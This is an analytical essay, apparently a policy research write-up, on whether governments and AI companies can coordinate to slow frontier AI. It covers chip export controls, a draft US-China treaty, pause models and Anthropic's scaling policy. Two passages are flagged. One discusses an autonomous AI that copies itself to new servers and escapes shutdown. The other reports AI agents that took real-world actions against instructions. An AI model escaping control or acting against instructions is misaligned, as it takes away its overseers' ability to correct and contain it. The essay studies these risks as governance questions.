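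*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese customers currently want more than it can make. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half the number of those chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Each is equivalent to about half an H100, so together they would give DeepSeek roughly as much computing power as Horinger has now.

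Still, a developer doesn't need to match Nvidia's total output to train one good model. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham sets out to test that claim against engineering estimates. If the claim is true, a Chinese company can already train a large model without American chips, although a trillion parameters alone don't make it a frontier model.

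Developers need other actors' cooperation almost entirely for training. A developer that starts from an open-weight model needs only a few chips to run it, and benefits from training that someone else paid to do on 100,000 chips. Barnett adds that if AI models become able to do AI research themselves, progress could come from running models as well as from training them, and developers would depend less on the small group of leading researchers. At that point, a refusal by ASML, a memory maker or the governor of Texas would affect only developers that still needed to buy equipment or build facilities.

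## Restraint by one actor or a small group

Premise 4, that effective restraint needs nearly all of the capable actors, combines how many actors have to stop with how many have to agree. A government can hold back a developer without its agreement by cutting off its chips, so an agreement among a few actors could in principle restrain nearly everyone. A delay of some months may also be worth having even if some actors never stop.

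### A leader that spends its lead

An actor that is ahead can slow down without anyone's consent and still be first. If a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival keeps going at full speed, the company can halt for six months or work at half speed for a year before the rival catches up. The extra six months help only if the company uses them for safety work it would otherwise have skipped or done too late.

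Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and, according to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Its restraint may have delayed the public race by some months, but it also meant that Anthropic lost the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. Anthropic delayed only the release and kept developing models, and one rival's launch was enough to end the delay.

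How long an actor can pause before a rival catches up depends on its lead over the nearest one. Anthropic was 93 days ahead of the best open-weight model in December 2026, but if OpenAI were only three weeks behind, Anthropic could pause for only three weeks before OpenAI caught up. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stopped, they could pause for as long as their joint lead over everyone else. Each actor that joins can therefore add time, from perhaps weeks for one company to a couple of years for the United States and China together, by the estimate of Scher and colleagues. Premise 4 is too strong if "effective" means having any effect, but more plausible if restraint has to last for many years.

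Carlsmith points out that a company that lets others overtake it could still put more of its resources into safety research and give the results away. That would reduce the danger from whoever took the lead, provided they used the research.

### Export controls on chips and lithography

A government can restrain developers abroad through a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers control and that developers cannot quickly replace. For example, ASML has no commercial reason to refuse a customer for its chipmaking machines, but the Dutch government can forbid the sale.

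The Dutch government first restricted exports under American pressure in 2019, when it let ASML's license to ship an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China expire. ASML has not sold one there. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The American rules also cover many foreign products that depend on American technology. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just under the limits, and the United States restricted those a year later. The Dutch government began requiring licenses for some of ASML's less advanced machines in September 2023 and added two older models a year after that. In December 2024 the United States also restricted high-bandwidth memory.

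American policy then changed direction several times.

| Date | American decision | Effect on exports |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration limits AI chip exports to most countries | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a license for the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market | Tighter |
| May 2025 | It drops the Biden limits before companies have to comply | Looser |
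| August 2025 | It agrees to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| September 2025 | It extends trade restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Tighter |
| November 2025 | It suspends the subsidiary rule for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | It lets companies apply to sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's computing power | Looser |

None of these decisions needed a vote in Congress. Export controls are therefore a counterexample to the idea that restraint always needs many to agree, but the administration could lift them as easily as it imposed them. China also had a chokepoint of its own. In October 2025 it announced wide controls on rare earths, which manufacturers everywhere need, and the two governments suspended their newest restrictions together the next month. (Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying the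 H20, partly to help domestic chipmakers, so looser American rules did not lead to a corresponding rise in sales.)

The controls have had some effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. But China has a model only about three months behind the frontier, with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. The controls therefore seem to have limited the amount of AI Chinese companies can run more than the quality of their best models. Nobody can observe how much further along Chinese developers would be without the controls. Huawei also gained customers who could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips, which may weaken the chokepoint in the long run, although China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022.

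The United States adopted these controls mainly to stay ahead of China. A government could slow the whole frontier if it held back its rivals and then used its larger lead to slow its own developers and work on safety, but so far the United States has done only the first. Similar controls would restrain American developers only if the United States applied them to its own companies, or if the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea refused to supply their most powerful ally.

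### Rules that companies follow everywhere

A large jurisdiction can also influence companies elsewhere by regulating what they sell in its market. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in the 1990s, after the state's car emission standards, which carmakers and other states came to adopt. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar Brussels effect. She argued that it requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, companies must find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate version for each market.

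The last condition often fails for AI. Consider a hypothetical company that earns $100 billion a year, $20 billion of it in Europe.

| European rule | Yearly cost to the company | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | $50 million | Comply, and the whole world can read the plan |
| Wait six months before releasing a model | $10 billion if it waits everywhere, $2 billion if only in Europe | Make only Europeans wait |
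| Stop training larger models anywhere | $40 billion | Leave Europe and lose $20 billion |

Real cases roughly follow this pattern. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, OpenAI introduced a setting that let users keep their conversations out of training, and offered it worldwide. But in 2024 Meta declined to release its new image-processing Llama models in Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which mostly requires them to assess risks and document what they do. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

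Laws can also spread when other legislatures copy them, as New York did when it weakened its RAISE Act to match California's SB 53. California has the added advantage that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based there. But SB 53 mainly requires transparency. Spreading laws this way works well for rules that are cheap to follow, so it can help others see what developers are doing. It is a poor way to slow training, because a company can train in another jurisdiction or keep its training secret until it has something to sell.

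### A coalition led by the United States and China

In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in which a small group acts first and presses the others to join. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

All countries could join the agreement, and perhaps 190 would, but an Executive Council of the United States and China would govern it. The two would have to agree on every new measure, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system. In Tsebelis's terms, they would be the two veto players, though the council could admit other powerful states later. Scher and colleagues keep the number of vetoes small so that the agreement can change quickly.

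The main limits would apply to the number of computing operations in a training run.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval and monitoring, using only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10^23 operations. These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24.

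To enforce the limits, members would have to find existing AI chips and put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. A cluster at that limit can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Running at half that speed, someone's hidden cluster could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 operations in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24.

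The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same chips. Restrictions on research would be much harder to police. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new techniques in two leading models using less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But testing whether an idea still works in a large model takes many more chips, and perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. His 28 possible checks include interviews with researchers, inspectors inside companies and rewards for whistleblowers. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

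Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of these countries still pursued superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually take more forceful action to disrupt the project. Carlsmith mentions a related idea: countries could cooperate to build data centers in places where the other participants could attack them if cooperation broke down.

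The draft would still require nearly everyone to stop, but only two governments would have to agree at the start. Those two are also the hardest to persuade, since most frontier development takes place in their territory and the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and suggest starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures. A coalition would also need more than economic power to coerce others. Sanctions might persuade a country that needs foreign chips, but they did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and an attack on the data centers of a nuclear-armed state could start a war.

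Two vetoes can also make an agreement hard to change. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell, either government could refuse to lower the 10^24 limit, just as either could refuse to raise it.

### How many countries a treaty should need

A treaty's participation rule sets who must join before the treaty binds anyone. A high threshold protects early members from having to restrain themselves while their rivals do not, but it makes the treaty less likely to take effect.

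| Treaty and year it opened for signature | Who had to ratify it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | In force within about two months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The same three and 40 others | In force in 1970; China and France joined in 1992 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | 11 states with at least two-thirds of world consumption of the restricted chemicals | In force in 1989; every UN member has since joined |
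| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Any 50 states | In force in 2021 without any nuclear-armed state |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. More than 170 states have ratified it, but eight of the 44 have not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Of the eight, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. Even if each of the 44 had independently had a 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify was only about 41%. The negotiators required all 44 because some nuclear powers did not want to be bound while India stayed free to test. India objected to the requirement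 and refused to sign.

The treaty has still had some influence. Most nuclear powers had stopped testing by the time it opened for signature or soon afterward, and governments set up a worldwide network to detect explosions even though the treaty is not in force. The 2017 treaty has the opposite weakness, since it took effect without any nuclear-armed states. It therefore matters which countries must ratify an AI treaty before it takes effect. The Montreal Protocol's rule worked well because it counted states' shares of the consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, and only the very largest consumers could hold up the start alone. The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave them an economic reason to join.

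In the first example, five actors are each 90% likely to agree to a pause, and the chance that all five agree is 59%. The chance that at least four agree is 92%. An agreement among only four would help only if they could contain the fifth or if the fifth's development mattered less than theirs.

A conditional promise lets an actor choose how many participants it requires before it will hold back. Suppose one government will hold back if at least two governments do, counting itself. Two others will hold back if at least three do, a fourth if at least four do, and a fifth never will. None of them will hold back alone, so if each waits for another to start, nobody does. If they exchange binding promises, the first four can hold back together, since a group of four meets all their conditions. But if the first government leaves, only three remain, so the fourth leaves too, and then the other two.

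AI companies already make some conditional promises, but these can weaken restraint. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards. He proposes a public registry in which companies and governments would say in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. They might also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act. Without such a penalty, a company can easily promise to stop "if the others do" because it would lose little by breaking the promise.

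### What the companies proposed in 2026

In June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a pause. Its report *When AI Builds Itself* warned that AI might soon design its own successors, and Anthropic wanted companies to be able to check whether rivals had really slowed down. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes its fear that a slowdown might otherwise let "the least cautious actors catch up". This is close to premise 4.

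OpenAI thought governments should decide. *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that no single lab or company should set the pace. A few days later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

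In September Anthropic's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models so that safety work could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Anthropic also proposed that labs measure how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs divide their computing power. It published its own figures and planned to let outside evaluators check them (Anthropic, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

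OpenAI's proposal in November added perplexity as a possible measure for the limits. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text, which is what developers first train it to do, in a stage called pretraining. It is e raised to the model's average loss, where the loss on each piece of text is −ln p and p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's results back to GPT-3.5 and suggested that each lab commit not to pass a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

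On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed shared measures but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a limit on perplexity would encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning instead.

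Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much progress would continue under such a limit. It compares open-weight models whose base versions predicted text equally well. Newer models still scored higher on a general index of capability, and scores rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading labs, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so that a year's worth of improvement would take about 23 months. However, Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, and labs under a cap would have more reason to improve everything other than perplexity.

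Each company's sincerity is hard to judge. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and objected to letting the industry police itself. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before its June appeal. A common limit could help the leader by stopping rivals from overtaking it. But OpenAI, which Karpf described as losing to Anthropic, also proposed a common limit, so protecting a lead cannot be the whole explanation.

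OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged figures in less than two weeks, without a treaty. This is a small example of one actor going first and another reciprocating, though publishing a graph requires giving up far less than stopping a training run. The two companies have not agreed on a first limit, and an agreement between them would still leave out Google and every Chinese developer.

### Antitrust law

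American companies may also risk a lawsuit if they agree with each other to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can delay its own model for safety reasons, but if rivals agree to delay theirs, customers can argue that they have lost better or cheaper products. A successful plaintiff can collect three times its damages.

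Chatbot subscribers made such a claim in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, less than a week after Amodei's essay. They argued that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, so the claim looks weak unless the plaintiffs find more evidence. But a detailed pact with limits and penalties would give future plaintiffs that evidence.

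A safety motive might not legally protect AI companies that agree to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors could not justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could try to argue that a narrow safety standard differs from a general limit on progress, but the broader the slowdown, the harder that would be.

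The Associated Press reported that Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao called the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Their suspicion has some basis, because an agreement to train smaller models could also save the companies money and reduce the pressure to cut prices. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

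Companies without an exemption can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, though its answer does not bind private plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. Pachocki's version of the OpenAI proposal, in which each lab adopts the limit individually, would probably be legally safer than a contract between the labs. But any lab could abandon it more easily, and a court might still infer an agreement if the labs had worked out the limit together.

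A limit set by law would avoid most of the problem, since a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals. It would also bind American developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement, though Congress would first have to pass any federal limit.

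## Restraint as a commitment that must be renewed

A limit on AI development has to be adopted and then kept in force. Premise 5 is that restraint must be renewed, while development is permanent once it has happened. The need for renewal is partly a matter of arithmetic.

Suppose that n parties agree to hold back, that the agreement ends as soon as one of them leaves, and that each leaves in any given year with probability q. If they decide independently, the chance that the agreement survives T years is

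(1 − q)^(nT)

If each of five parties has an independent 2% chance of leaving an agreement each year, the chance that all five stay for ten years is 0.98^50, or about 36%, even though each party alone has an 82% chance of staying that long. With two such parties, the chance that both stay would be 67%. For the chance that all five stay to reach 90%, each one's yearly risk of leaving could be only about 0.2%.

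Governments' decisions are correlated, which can help an agreement last. If all five would leave in the same year for the same reasons, they behave like a single party, and the agreement has an 82% chance of surviving. But one departure can provoke others. If the agreement could continue with four members, it would have a 77% chance of surviving with independent exits, but if the first departure always led to a second, the chance would fall back to 36%.

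Punishment works by lowering q. If the threat of sanctions halved q to 1% a year, the chance of restraint lasting ten years would rise from 36% to about 60%. But the threat has to be believable, and a country that trades heavily with the one that left may not want to impose sanctions.

Some exits are reversible. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. If a party that had left had a 50% chance of returning each year, all five would be members about 82% of the time in the long run. In an AI agreement, however, a country that returned would still have whatever it had built while it was out.

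### Why a pause may get harder to keep

The formula also treats the risk that a participant will leave as the same every year. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, describes how a pause between two countries could become harder to sustain even if neither changes its mind. Gan wanted to test proposals such as Plan A from the AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would pause for five years.

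The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion supplies 81% of its progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to pick up, so it slows as it gets closer and takes 12 months to catch up.

In a simplified version, where the follower's own research goes at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

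T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is diffusion divided by the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. When u is 3.9, the follower takes about twice as long as the original lag to catch up.

Now suppose that both countries pause. The gap between their models stays the same, but both keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. So the longer the follower waits before secretly resuming, the less time it needs to catch up. Catching up takes 12 months if it resumes at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The leader will lose its lead unless it discovers the breakout within the response window, which is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program.

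Monitoring must make a breakout worth less, on average, than complying. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 from a breakout that nobody answers, and 1.0 if both race. A breakout stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery in time reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the time available for discovery shrinks, keeping the chance at 32% requires more intensive inspections, which cost more. Monitoring is worth at most 1.5 to each country, which is what it gains from cooperating rather than racing.

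| Months into the pause | Response window, if the leader can restart at once | Monitoring cost for each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, after which the agreement no longer holds. Other assumptions give very different dates.

| Change to the example | Cooperation holds through |
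|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| The leader needs a month to restart | Month 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, and so more valuable, without making a breakout more attractive. If monitoring costs half as much, a breakout has too little time left to succeed from month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause.

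These dates are not forecasts, because they rest on assumed payoffs. Gan says no evidence guides the values a government puts on survival and control. The example also assumes fairly mild dangers. When Gan uses the much higher risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a breakout, so its threat to do so is not credible.

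The direction of the result is more believable than the dates, but it depends on chips accumulating during the pause. A treaty that also capped chip production would push the dates back. Gan also solves only one round of decisions at a time, and notes that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier because each side would have future cooperation to lose.

### Which losses governments could reverse

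Countries that saw Gan's time limit approaching could buy better monitoring or restrict chips. Other losses are harder to repair. Barnett lists fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint, and rates five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

| Reversibility | What would go wrong |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Training becomes much more efficient, or new methods replace it; someone builds or releases a catastrophically dangerous model, or releases AI that acts autonomously |
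| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; developers learn to train large models across many small clusters; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries |
| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to punish violations |

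The most extreme case is a dangerous autonomous AI that could copy itself to new servers and obtain its own computing power. Such a system might survive almost anything governments did to it. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions and a shutdown of the global internet as ways to stop it. Even these might fail, partly because some data centers are shielded against such pulses.

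Hidden chips are a less dramatic problem. Smugglers leave few records, and a government that expects a worldwide ban may stockpile chips. Investigators could still find hidden chips later, but only with strong political support.

Governments can reverse a refusal to allow inspections, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they opened nuclear sites to each other under the START treaties. But even if a mistaken refusal lasts only two years, it may lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, and the consequences can last indefinitely.

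Everything in the first row of the table is knowledge or software, while most items in the last row are political choices. This supports premise 5, but the ratings are Barnett's judgments, and he considers only how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, not how the ability to develop it might fade.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted less than two and a half years, even though a company's own pledge should be the easiest kind of restraint to keep up because the company needs nobody else's consent.

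In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. The original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, said Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

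On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with narrower promises, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It will now delay a highly capable model as necessary if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind.

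Anthropic's main reason is close to premise 4. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. An executive was blunter, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

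In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act. The political climate had also turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards alone, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers.

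Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. The timing supports the critics, because Anthropic said it was changing the policy before it reached the levels where compliance would be hardest. A promise does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it just before it becomes hard to keep.

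The old promise was weaker than it sounded, however. It already contained the exception for careless rivals that Mengesha noted, and Anthropic had narrowed its rules before. In May 2025, the month it first applied a stricter security standard, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to stop, arguing that few employees could steal a model. The company's board must approve any change to the policy and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before doing so, but no outsider can block a change. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

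Other developers also made their restraint depend on rivals. OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if rivals had weaker safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had really changed, announcing the adjustment and checking that it did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month called for stopping development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a danger that rivals' models already posed might not count.

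These clauses give each company a stated reason to weaken its safeguards if a rival weakens its own, much as one country's exit from a treaty can provoke another's. They could also encourage companies to strengthen their safeguards when rivals do, but only if each company can tell how careful its rivals are.

Anthropic has nevertheless held back since it dropped the promise. In April it added a sentence to the policy to clarify that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, according to its list of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported in early September that both Anthropic and OpenAI had recently paused training after their AI agents took real-world actions against instructions.

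On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay in January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which is weak evidence that investors did not see the delay as a disaster. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had also paused some general releases until it could improve the filters that detect misuse.

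So Anthropic's pauses depend on what its leaders think at the time, not on the old promise. Its chief executive still considers a full halt "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

### Development needs renewing too

Much of development also has to be renewed, which Premise 5 leaves out. Every year a developer needs more money, chips and electricity, and its staff must choose to stay. Companies usually write off AI chips over about five or six years, so even maintaining current computing capacity costs money. If everyone stopped paying, the frontier would stop advancing even without a treaty.

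Development continues even if only one developer keeps going. If each of five developers had an independent 80% chance of having to stop in a given year, there would still be a 67% chance that at least one carried on. Investors and staff would therefore have to abandon nearly all of the developers to have the same effect as an agreement to stop.

Knowledge can also fade. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They interviewed weapons designers at American laboratories and concluded that the work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, later engineers might have to reinvent much of what the designers knew.

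History gives this some support. British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war, yet Britain needed more than five years to build its own after deciding to do so in 1947. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from a spy and still didn't have a bomb until 1949. In the 2000s the US government found that it no longer knew how to make a material codenamed Fogbank, which it needed for one of its warheads. It had kept few records, and nearly all the people who had made the material in the 1980s had left. Relearning the process took years and tens of millions of dollars.

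However, the government did relearn it. People who reinvent something know it can work, and they usually have some of the old documents and equipment. Uninvention in MacKenzie and Spinardi's sense would mean a long delay for anyone who wanted the weapons back.

Frontier AI development also relies on tacit knowledge. Scher notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. A team that has not trained a large model for ten years would probably be bad at guessing which ideas will work at scale. A worldwide halt could let this skill decay, especially if the best researchers found other careers.

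Knowledge of how to build AI would probably fade less during a halt than knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, for two reasons. Much AI research is already in public papers and code, whereas bomb designers worked in secret. And AI systems may come to do most AI research. Scher points out that such systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. Skill stored in a model would also survive the retirement of everyone who built it. A halt would therefore be more likely to make the knowledge fade if it began before AI could do this work, but it would have to last for decades rather than a year or two.

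### When restraint becomes routine

The survival formula applies when any party can leave, as in a treaty or a voluntary pact. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. A company cannot withdraw from a statute, which stays in force until legislators repeal it.

How long restraint is likely to last depends heavily on how many parties it takes to end it. Suppose the same five parties each have an independent 2% chance in any year of wanting to end the restraint. If any one of them can end it, it has a 36% chance of lasting ten years. If three of the five must want to end it in the same year, it has a 99.9% chance. Premise 5 is therefore much weaker for restraint within one country. It is stronger between countries, because governments seldom give up the right to leave an agreement.

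Institutions can also enforce restraint every day without anyone having to agree to it again. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has permanently stationed inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher notes that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He suggests similar measures for restrictions on AI research. Once these measures are in place, inspectors and informants have their own reasons to continue their work, just as a developer's staff do.

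Over time, a norm might lower the risk that a member leaves. If the 2% risk fell by a quarter each year as governments got used to the agreement, the chance of surviving ten years would be 68% instead of 36%, and the chance of surviving forever would be about 67%. If the risk stayed constant, any agreement would eventually end. It is hard to know which is more realistic for AI, because habit and trust would push the risk down while growing stocks of chips would push it up.

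### What would remain after a halt

Development is irreversible to very different degrees, depending on which part of it one means.

| Part of development | What would happen if all frontier work stopped |
|---|---|
| Published methods | They would stay available |
| Released models | Anyone with a copy and a few chips could keep using them |
| Unreleased models | Developers could delete them but could not prove it |
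| Tacit skill | It would fade over decades, unless AI systems had it too |
| Chips and data centers | They would age and need replacing |
| The next frontier model | It would not exist |

The second half of premise 5 is therefore right about published methods and released models but wrong about the next advance, which somebody has to choose to make and pay for. A limit on future training would require developers to stop doing something expensive and difficult. That is far easier to enforce than a limit on what people do with models they already have, which would have to cover more with each release.

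A lapse in restraint does lasting damage only if someone uses it to do something irreversible. If a country left an agreement for three months and bought chips, inspectors could count them when it came back. If it instead trained and released a dangerous model in that time, its return would achieve much less.

Safety research done during a pause also remains useful after the pause ends. In Gan's model, a two-year pause that both countries spend on safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, even though they resume development afterward. That result assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If both countries complete their programs, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 79%.

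## Focusing events and sudden policy change

For about fourteen years, Congress failed to pass a general law on liability for oil spills, partly because the House wanted to preempt state laws and many senators did not. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled some 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had the same veto points as before, but within seventeen months it passed the Oil Pollution Act, with no votes against the final text in either chamber. The act left states free to set stricter liability.

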